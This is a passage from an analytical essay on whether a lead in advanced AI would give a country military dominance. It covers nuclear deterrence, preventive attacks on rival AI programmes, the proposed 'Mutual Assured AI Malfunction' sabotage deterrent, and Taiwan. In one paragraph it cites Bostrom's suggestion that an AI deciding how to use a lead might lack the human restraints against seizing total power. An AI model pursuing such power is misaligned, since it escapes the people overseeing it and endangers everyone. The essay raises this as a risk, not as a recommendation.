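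James Fearon, in his chapter of the Perry World House collection, imagines an AI with brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work. Somebody would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small design decisions and teach an army to use the drones. The people involved want different things and know things they don't share, and a more intelligent AI would not remove those difficulties. Fearon suspects that whichever country makes its defence industry far more efficient will benefit most militarily, and he thinks achieving that depends more on society and government than on AI.

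Aschenbrenner expects robots to do most of this work. He predicts that robot factories would multiply, the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and the country would soon have millions of interceptors and billions of drones. The leader might eventually build such an arsenal, but ordinary factories have to build the first robots, and rivals with satellites can watch the new plants going up.

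Software can be deployed much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The company also thinks a government could deploy a new capability of this kind within weeks.

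Cyberattack is therefore the most likely way to turn a short lead into military power. Fearon accepts that a country could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while, if it could disable its rival's command networks and find every intrusion into its own. But the same models also help defenders. Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in a month than they had in all of 2025. Fearon adds that governments unsure whether a rival has broken into their systems would have less confidence in any complicated operation, and so might be slower to start a war.

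### Copying, theft and catching up

China has stayed close behind the United States so far. Epoch AI, a research group that compares models on a common index, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them, so the average also roughly measures how far open models trailed. In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead to be "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

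If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, models seven months ahead can finish tasks nearly four times as long. That lead could be worth a great deal to a software company, but it is much shorter than the 20-to-30-year technological lead in the Gulf War.

Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers but have stayed so close by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and by distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). It thinks governments could lengthen the lead to between one and two years by stopping both. It also says Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private, which would make the gap harder to measure from outside.

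Theft could shorten a country's lead very quickly. Aschenbrenner writes that someone could explain the key methods in an hour's call. A spy who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would not need to train a new one. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that American laboratories were so badly protected that China could get in easily. His case for dominance therefore depends on better security than he thought they had.

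A country that stole the leading model would still need chips to run it. Anthropic cites estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and that with tighter export controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about 11 automated researchers for every one in China. They would not make discoveries 11 times as fast, because many would duplicate one another's work, but they would give the United States an advantage that China could not eliminate by stealing the model.

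Aschenbrenner is less confident that chips would hold China back. He thinks China could make older but adequate chips in large numbers and build power stations for them much faster than the United States can. The two best-known arguments for an American lead therefore disagree about whether secrets or chips would sustain it. Chips seem more likely to, since China has had more trouble making them than Aschenbrenner expected and its laboratories complain of a shortage.

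### Whether rivals could still retaliate

A country that lost the race might still have nuclear weapons, and Fearon points out that these give even weak countries a lot of protection. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, yet nobody can safely invade it. He compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the dispute. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A richer and better-armed country can lose such an auction to one with more at stake. To avoid the auction, the country that won the AI race would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

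Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines. Fearon replies that the attacker would have to destroy all of them at about the same time, together with the mobile launchers, the bombers and any hidden stores of weapons. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60%. Raising the chance for each submarine to 99% raises the chance of destroying all ten to about 90%. That still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one submarine survives with enough warheads to destroy several cities.

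This calculation treats each hunt as a separate event, but one new kind of sensor might expose the whole fleet at once. A rival would then have to hide its submarines differently, perhaps by sending out decoys. Fearon also relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining readings from so many sensors into one reliable picture may be beyond any computer.

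**Mobile missiles.** Launchers on trucks present a similar problem on land. In the Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses as an example, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles, but a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any mobile launchers. Sensors have improved a lot since 1991, and an AI that could watch every road would be far better at the search. Aschenbrenner also imagines millions of mouse-sized drones slipping across the border to sabotage the launchers. But the defender can build tunnels and dummy trucks, and it would have good reason to move its launchers as soon as it found a drone.

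An attacker might instead try to block the order to fire. Amodei worries about cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches and about attempts to influence the people who operate nuclear weapons. Fearon answers that governments can disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protect their orders with printed tables of random codes. Any disruption to communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored.

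No government could rehearse an entire first strike. An AI might put the chance of success at 98%, but it would have no real first strikes to check its estimate against, and leaders who relied on it would risk losing their own cities if it was wrong.

**Missile defence.** A shield against nuclear missiles would have to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its partners reported intercepting 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same success rate would let three through. He expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Fearon replies that the other side can add decoys and use missiles that change course at random. If missiles became useless, that side could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the rival's cities, as traffickers do with drugs, or release underwater drones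 near the rival's ports. These weapons would be extremely dangerous to keep, but they would make it hard for any government to feel safe behind a shield.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They write that such speculation might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. A gorilla might worry about a human's strength and never think of a rifle. In his list, Fearon does mainly respond to methods that people have already thought of, and he concedes that he doesn't know what anyone could do if AI learned to control the minds of leaders and weapons crews.

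But some of Fearon's limits apply to any intelligence. An AI cannot predict how a general's coin will land without the necessary information, and it cannot reliably forecast a war that depends on countless unrecorded details. He also warns against assuming AI could have every power that the laws of physics permit. If it did, racing to get those powers first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them. The gorilla comparison is similarly weak as an argument for racing, because if we can't guess what a superintelligence could do, no government can plan on using one to disarm its rivals.

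Fearon's argument is more convincing, at least for the early years, because an attacker needs near certainty, so a defender only has to leave some doubt. His case is weakest on timing, since new submarines take years to build and some of his other countermeasures would take nearly as long to organise. A leading country that attacked within months of its discovery might face forces designed for an earlier period. Decoys and disconnected networks are quicker to arrange, so governments that want to keep their deterrents could start with those.

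Amodei also raises the possibility that a leader could take over other countries through surveillance and propaganda without ever doing anything obvious enough to call for a nuclear response. Fearon thinks AI propaganda is more likely to leave people divided and distrustful than to unite them behind whoever controls it. Such division could badly weaken a country, but it would not give a foreign government control over it.

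Nuclear deterrence gives much less protection to countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help the country leading in AI take territory from such a country, or territory that a nuclear power would not risk its own cities to defend. China, for example, might use AI to target American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers still have to cross open ground. Even if he is wrong, the leading country would gain only a regional military advantage, which would matter enormously to Taiwan but would not give China control of the United States.

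### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had shown at Hiroshima and Nagasaki that it would use them. It still could not control the Soviet Union. Moscow rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Harry Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the same type that had dropped the atomic bombs, although these aircraft could not carry them.

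During its nuclear monopoly, the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the bombs might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

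American leaders were also unwilling to use their advantage fully. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, but the public had just finished one war and did not want another. Discussing this episode in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that scruples, uncertainty, cost and disagreements within a government can keep people from seizing total power, and that an AI might have none of these restraints. A lead could therefore be more dangerous if people let an AI decide how to use it.

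The US nuclear monopoly ended sooner than most American officials expected. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, using a design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had helped them copy. AI Frontiers grants that the bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but argues that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever. Kennedy estimated that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war.

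An advocate of dominance can fairly reply that a monopoly on superintelligence would differ from the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. A superintelligence might help design its successor and invent many weapons, including ways to disable an enemy's forces without killing millions of people. A democratic government would find such weapons easier to use than atomic bombs. The owner of a superintelligence could also copy it within minutes, while the United States needed years to build a large stock of bombs.

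Other differences favour the rivals. Stalin had no nuclear weapons when the American monopoly began, but China and Russia have them now. The Soviet Union needed four years to catch up, even with good spies, while Chinese laboratories have lately trailed American ones by months. To keep its monopoly, the United States would have had to stop Soviet scientists from working, by invading the Soviet Union or threatening to bomb it. The first country to reach superintelligence would face a similar choice, probably with less time to make it.

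This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's deal. According to Rendall and colleagues, he seems to assume that the United States could either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that the Trump administration would make safety the purpose of the deal. The Gulf War is a poor precedent for imposing terms on a defeated enemy, since the coalition stopped after 100 hours and Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another 12 years. The West's advantage in 1991 did not last either. Russia kept its arsenal, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and China grew into the rival Amodei now worries about most.

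### When governments believe it anyway

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Leaders who overestimate what the winner would gain may race for an advantage that does not exist while running a real risk of losing control of AI.

A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may also decide it has to act soon. It might attack the rival's AI programme or change how it handles its own nuclear weapons. If it thinks its submarines will soon be easy to find, it could shorten the time needed to launch its missiles or let local commanders fire without orders from the capital. Either step makes an accidental war more likely, even if the submarines would have stayed hidden. Rendall and colleagues make this point in reply to Fearon, who also expects efforts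 to restore deterrence to bring new dangers.

AI Frontiers argues that if Chinese military planners believed the United States was on track to build superintelligence, they would have to choose between lasting subordination and military action. This leaves out catching up, which China has been pursuing with some success, but officials who believed that a lead of months would be decisive might not think they had time.

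Russia has already reacted strongly to a much weaker threat. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defences, and it later built a few dozen long-range interceptors, mainly to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Russia had far more warheads than these could have stopped, but it still developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean and past any missile shield. Fearon thinks Russian worries about American missile defence contributed to the decision.

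## Attacking a rival's AI programme before it succeeds

Russia answered American missile defences by developing a new weapon, which took many years. A government that expected a rival to build superintelligence soon might not have that long. It could instead try to stop the rival by hacking the computers that train the model, sabotaging a power station or bombing a data centre.

An attack on a rival's AI programme before it succeeds would be preventive, because it would aim to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. The textbook example is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border. Karl Mueller notes in the Perry World House collection that pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

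Many writers on AI call both kinds of attack "preemptive", but most of the attacks they discuss are preventive. A very fast transition to superintelligence could make the two kinds hard to tell apart. If a new system could design usable weapons within days, a nervous government might call the threat imminent before its rival had decided to use the system.

### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes don't. A rising state may offer its rival generous terms today, but nobody can force it to keep them once it is strong enough to demand better ones. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

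Suppose countries A and B share influence worth 1 a year, and each values next year's influence at 0.9 of this year's. If they fight, the winner keeps all the influence permanently, which is worth 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). A has a 50% chance of winning a war this year but will have an 80% chance from next year on. Fighting a war reduces B's payoff by 1.

If B fights now, it has an even chance of getting 10 and loses 1 by fighting, so it can expect 4. If it waits, A will offer it just enough next year to keep it from fighting. B's chance of winning will by then be only 0.2, so a war would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to B, and the offer will be worth the same. Discounted to today, that is 0.9. A can also give up all of this year's influence, which adds 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to B, less than the 4 it expects from fighting now, so B attacks.

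In general, B attacks when

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

Here *δ* is the value of next year's influence relative to this year's, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and *c* is the cost of war to B. In the example, the left side is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. The formula applies as long as A's later offer still leaves B with something.

The speed of the change matters more than its size. If A's chance of winning rose by five percentage points a year for six years, it would still reach 80%, but B would not attack. In the first year the left side would be 0.495 − 0.5, which is below zero. A could keep the peace for another year by giving B 85% of that year's influence, and could make the later concessions too. A slow transition to advanced AI would leave similar room for bargaining, while a sudden one might require a larger concession than the leader could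 make.

B also has no reason to attack if war would do it enough damage. In this model B can't end up with less than nothing, so waiting is worth at least 1 to B if A gives up all of this year's influence. Once the damage from war exceeds 4, fighting is worth less than 1, however strong A will become. For a nuclear power, losing several cities would surely do that much damage. But a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to kill its people, or rule them forever, would consider defeat worse than zero and might accept a much greater risk to avoid it.

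According to power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski put forward in 1958, the risk of war depends on a state's attitude to the existing order as well as its strength, and is highest when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as the dominant state. The American economy overtook Britain's in the nineteenth century without a war, partly because the United States found much of the order Britain had built acceptable. The theory does not fit AI neatly, because the United States is already the dominant state and would also be the one whose power suddenly grew if its companies succeeded first.

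### How the case for racing gives a rival a reason to attack

*The Manhattan Trap* applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. Advocates of a race believe that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman don't claim this themselves, but ask what a rival who believed it would do.

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
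2. Governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.
3. China or Russia would therefore see an American project nearing success as a threat to its existence.
4. Either country could attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, and might hope to keep the war limited. It could use hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons.
5. The United States might not respond with an all-out nuclear attack, since it would want to survive too. The rival might prefer that risk to permanent subjection.

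The first two premises are the usual reasons for racing, so anyone who accepts them should expect a race to create a serious risk of war.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack. The rival might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to beat it. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that uses so much electricity and so many chips and researchers would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold back because it thought it could win, but that requires a close race, which would leave the leader no time for safety.

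If spies can steal the leader's model, the rival can keep up and the leader gains little from racing. Security tight enough to prevent theft gives the rival more reason to attack. Gathering the whole project at one site to keep spies out would also give an attacker a single target.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from seeing a threat to attacking it. A government needs much weaker evidence to race than to bomb a nuclear power. If it saw a 10% chance that superintelligence would bring dominance, it might spend hundreds of billions of dollars as insurance, but starting a war on the same estimate would be reckless. The argument therefore works better against people who, like Leopold Aschenbrenner, are confident that the winner would dominate than against a government that is only hedging.

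Timing is another difficulty. Katzke and Futerman think dominance would require a very rapid leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. But a rapid leap would also give rivals little warning, so they would have to attack early, based on a forecast, when they would be least sure that the danger was real.

The third way out also describes the present fairly well. Chinese laboratories trail American ones by months and expect to keep up, and a government that hopes to catch up has little reason to risk a war. Katzke and Futerman are right that such a close race leaves little time for safety, but that danger is separate from the risk of a preventive attack.

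Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a strategy game in which teams usually play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes go to war to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. But players don't have to live with the consequences, and they know from the game that such AI is possible, whereas real leaders have to judge that for themselves.

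### How strong the pressure would be

The fullest study of the question is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It builds a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applies it to three scenarios. Burdette and Demelash assume that AGI would radically change the balance of power, which is the assumption that makes preventive war most likely, but still judge the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state that already had AGI would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a state without it would be to attack to prevent one.

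Fearon's condition helps explain why the absolute risk could be low. A government feels strong pressure to attack only if it expects a large and rapid shift of power, thinks an attack would work with consequences it could bear, and sees no better option, such as stealing the technology or building its own. China has several better options today, and an attack on the American homeland could lead to nuclear war.

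A country with a monopoly on AGI might find it easier to attack a rival's programme, because it would know from experience what AGI could do and might already have better cyber weapons than its target. Even so, the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and did not attack the Soviet programme. If a country that is behind expects the leader to attack rivals that try to catch up, it has more reason to act before the leader builds AGI.

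Mueller, who also works at RAND, points out that an attack will happen only if the race gives leaders a motive and deterrence then fails. He thinks writers on AI have concentrated on the motive and neglected deterrence, which has usually worked between great powers. China's leaders might lack the motive. They could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the results and try to put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

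Mueller is more concerned about small attacks than about invasions or missile barrages. An attacker might bribe a researcher or quietly damage a training run, and such operations can be cheap enough to be worth trying even with a slim chance of success. If the attacker also expects to stay anonymous, the threat of retaliation is a much weaker deterrent. Mueller groups the possible defences into three approaches.

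| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | Spread work across several sites and tighten security | The defender pays at once, and the attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected |
| Threaten and respond | Promise to retaliate for any attack | The threat is hard to believe after a minor attack and useless if nobody can identify the attacker |
| Reassure and reward | Offer openness or shared technology | A suspicious rival may not believe the offer, and either side can later withdraw it |

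The weakness of reassurance is again Fearon's commitment problem. Mueller suggests offering benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave well, so that neither has to trust a single large promise. He also warns that the approaches can conflict. For example, a country can't make its AI projects as safe as possible from attack and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Measures such as spare capacity and better ways of identifying an attacker should help without alarming anyone much.

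Uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or it might make leaders unwilling to risk a war over a danger they can't measure, according to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a RAND summary posted in Spanish. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI, because telling leaders that AI may soon transform world power helps them prepare but could also give them a reason to strike. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell the military value of AGI, though he admits that companies looking for investment have good reasons to do so.

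American analysts have begun to discuss attacks openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that officials rehearse when and how Washington would intervene to prevent China from developing AGI. It also recommends opening new diplomatic channels with China and preparing to steal AGI if China gets it first. A Chinese official might reasonably give more weight to the proposals for intervention and theft than to the one for diplomacy.

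### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rivals keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

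States would have two reasons to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states might begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this situation, whether or not they have recognised it.

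MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. But under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. For that threat to deter, they must be able to find the project and damage it badly enough, and be willing to take the risk. The government behind the project must also know that they are able and willing to do so.

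Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several measures to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would explain in advance how they might escalate, so that a minor cyberattack didn't look like the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, and improve their means of cyber sabotage so that they didn't need missiles. Inspections would help distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. Governments would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, because the threat might not deter them.

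Most controversially, states under MAIM would agree not to fortify their largest AI projects. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences. MAIM depends on sabotage remaining possible, which conflicts with much of RAND's advice on making sabotage less attractive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an opponent's new AI weapons, whoever is ahead. Mueller also mentions that a government could place likely targets near civilians to make its threats of retaliation more believable, while MAIM would put them in remote areas.

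### Whether rivals could see what they are meant to stop

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough to know when to attack. Satellites and trade records give some information about chips and data centres, but a better training method may leave no visible trace. The work is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Spying could itself cause trouble, because agents who learn how far a rival has got may also steal what their own side needs to catch up.

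Governments could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Even an intelligence service that is usually right could be a poor guide to when to attack. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence, and that the service detects 80% of real bids and raises a false alarm in 10% of years without one. It would correctly detect a bid in 4% of all years and raise a false alarm in 9.5%, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, about four in five alarms would be real.

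AI Frontiers also describes a spiral in which each government fears that the other is about to attack. If Washington thought Beijing believed an American breakthrough was near, Washington might expect sabotage and strike first. Fear of a preventive attack would then have led to a pre-emptive one, even if neither side had made a breakthrough.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments would be frightened and poorly informed with or without MAIM, and that agreed inspections would help. They add that in most projections AI takes months or years to improve itself into superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

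Abandoning MAIM would not make rivals easier to observe. But MAIM requires governments to be ready to act on what they believe rivals are doing, so bad information could do more harm under it than under a policy of waiting. MAIM's inspections seem more valuable than its threats, and a government would have good reason to want inspections even if it never intended to sabotage anyone.

China and the United States would not have equal knowledge of each other's AI work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, predicts that China will be able to follow technical work inside American projects because American security is probably too weak to prevent it. The paper also notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence. China might therefore know about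 an American breakthrough and still not think it worth attacking.

### Where the line would be

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the RAND researchers who had earlier criticised MAIM, argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. AI improves a little with each model, and governments don't agree on what AGI means. A nuclear test, by contrast, is a single event that instruments can detect thousands of kilometres away.

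Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research for the next generation without people. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. Courts likewise enforce words such as "reasonable" without defining them precisely.

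The proposed line is more useful than "AGI", but a laboratory could approach it slowly. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, though staff still direct the work. If staff gradually did less, outsiders would struggle to tell when the human role had become nominal. The comparison with the power grid has a similar weakness. Everyone would notice if hackers shut down the American grid, but a rival might need a spy inside a laboratory to learn that it had automated its research.

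Governments that talk to each other regularly may be able to manage disagreement about the line. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that they could also use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. This is risky because training runs can go wrong without sabotage, so the rival might mistake a deliberate warning for an ordinary fault.

### Whether sabotage would work

The RAND critic also considers the threat of large attacks not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hackers could do damage more cheaply, but engineers can often repair a system or restore a saved copy of a model. A successful attack might therefore delay the rival's programme by only a few months.

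Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja answer, raise a different problem. A government that gives up its project loses roughly as much as if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the government, an attempt costs 10, and rivals have an 80% chance of stopping it. The attempt is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, while giving up is worth 0. Giving up would be the better choice only if rivals had more than a 90% chance of stopping the attempt or could impose some further punishment. The example leaves out the danger of losing control of the system, which might persuade a government to stop for its own sake.

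In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could help even if it did not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose a less dangerous way of developing AI. If it fortified the project and refused to negotiate, other states would learn that it was seeking dominance and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Those steps could presumably include war, so Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede that MAIM might lead to the conflict it is meant to prevent.

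Critics also object to the threat itself, which Rehman and his colleagues call unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as officials realise what superintelligence could do. Until then, a country whose laboratories were working on medicines as well as weapons would probably see sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

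MAIM is more convincing as a description of what governments might do anyway than as a reliable form of deterrence. Intelligence services already spy on foreign laboratories and prepare ways to disrupt them. But deterrence depends on uncertain intelligence and on both sides agreeing which acts of sabotage are tolerable. The two sides might reach such an agreement through experience, but the superpowers learned to manage nuclear weapons partly through crises that could have gone much worse.

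### What governments did about nuclear programmes

Governments have faced similar choices before. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared Iraq would use to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, did not retaliate. The United Nations Security Council, with American support, condemned the attack, but Israel suffered fairly minor consequences.

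The effect on Iraq's nuclear programme was less clear. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and concluded that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical path but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, but the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

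An attack on Chinese data centres could have the same effect. Beijing has backed its AI companies without organising them into a single effort to build superintelligence, and a strike would give it a strong reason to do so in secret. Osirak was also an unusually easy target because it was one building in a country without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China each have many data centres and could retaliate with nuclear missiles.

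The American debate in the early 1960s over attacking China's nuclear programme is a closer comparison, because China was a large country that could fight back. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as evidence that a government can seriously consider crippling a rival's programme. President Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China, and in 1963 his envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one the following month.

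Officials had good reasons not to attack. A State Department study argued that a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power and that an attack would only delay them. American analysts also wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. It used uranium, so strikes on the plutonium plants might not have stopped it.

The two decisions fit Fearon's reasoning quite well. Israel thought an Iraqi bomb could threaten its existence and expected to suffer little harm from carrying out the raid. The United States expected a Chinese bomb to shift power only slightly, and an attack to bring a war that could be very damaging. It held back in 1964 even though China had no nuclear weapons, which suggests governments would be even more reluctant to attack a nuclear power over AI. But Johnson's advisers understood the weapon China was building. Leaders who believed a rival was about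 to gain permanent control over them would face a different decision, and no past case shows what they would do.

### Why Taiwan is the likeliest place for such a crisis

A government could slow a rival's AI programme without attacking the rival's territory. American companies depend on advanced chips from Taiwan, while export controls already deny China many of the best ones. A Chinese blockade of the island would therefore hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. It could begin with customs inspections or military exercises, which would leave Washington to decide whether to fire first.

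China also has reasons to act against Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI. *Symbolic Summit Carries Vital Political Meaning* (Su, 2026), written before Trump visited Beijing in May, lists trade, technology and Taiwan as China's priorities for the summit. China wanted looser controls on high technology and restraint in American arms sales to the island. Because the disputes over technology and Taiwan overlap, a government could misread a move in one as a move in the other. For example, Chinese leaders might impose a blockade over sovereignty, and American leaders might see it as an attempt to win the AI race. Each government might then respond to a threat the other had not meant to make.

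Official American policy is not to say whether the United States would fight for Taiwan. This may deter both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence, but it also lets Chinese leaders hope that the United States would stay out. They would have little reason to hope for that if they bombed data centres in Virginia. A limited attack on Taiwan is therefore hard to deter, because the target is valuable and the American response is uncertain.

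A conflict that began over Taiwan could also spread to AI facilities elsewhere. Mueller notes that in such a war either power might threaten or attack the other's AI sector to weaken it or force it to back down. Iran has already attacked data centres in its conflict with the United States, bombing Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

A blockade, however, would be a slow way to win the AI race. American companies would keep the chips they already had. Suppose the United States had 11 times as much computing power as China, the ratio that Anthropic cites for tighter export controls. If American computing power then stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need about three and a half years to catch up. Meanwhile, American laboratories could still improve their methods, and China would suffer from the collapse in trade along with everyone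 else. AI alone is therefore a poor reason for Beijing to attack, and it is more dangerous as an additional reason for leaders who already want to act.

Taiwan's chip plants could also protect it, since destroying or closing them would damage China's economy as well as America's. Some Taiwanese call them a "silicon shield". An invader could not be sure of capturing them in working order, because the machines are delicate and need foreign parts and engineers. American strategists have debated whether Taiwan should threaten to destroy the plants itself, so that China would gain nothing by seizing them.

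Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home, and TSMC has begun production in Arizona. If enough of the industry moves, a blockade of Taiwan will do less harm to American AI, weakening one of China's reasons to attempt it. But the move will take years. Taiwan could worry that Washington had less reason to defend it, and Chinese leaders who saw a blockade as useful leverage could worry that it was losing value.

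## War by miscalculation, and what it would destroy

A blockade of Taiwan could grow into a war that neither Beijing nor Washington had planned or wanted, unlike a war that began with a deliberate attack on a rival's AI programme. A collision at sea or a false radar reading could also lead to such a war if leaders misjudged it and acted before discovering their mistake.

Strategists call a crisis unstable when it gives governments reasons to strike first, even if each would rather not fight. Even AI short of AGI could make crises less stable by giving leaders less time to decide, leading them to trust bad advice from machines, making them fear losing their ability to retaliate, and making it hard to tell which side is stronger.

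### How armed forces use AI

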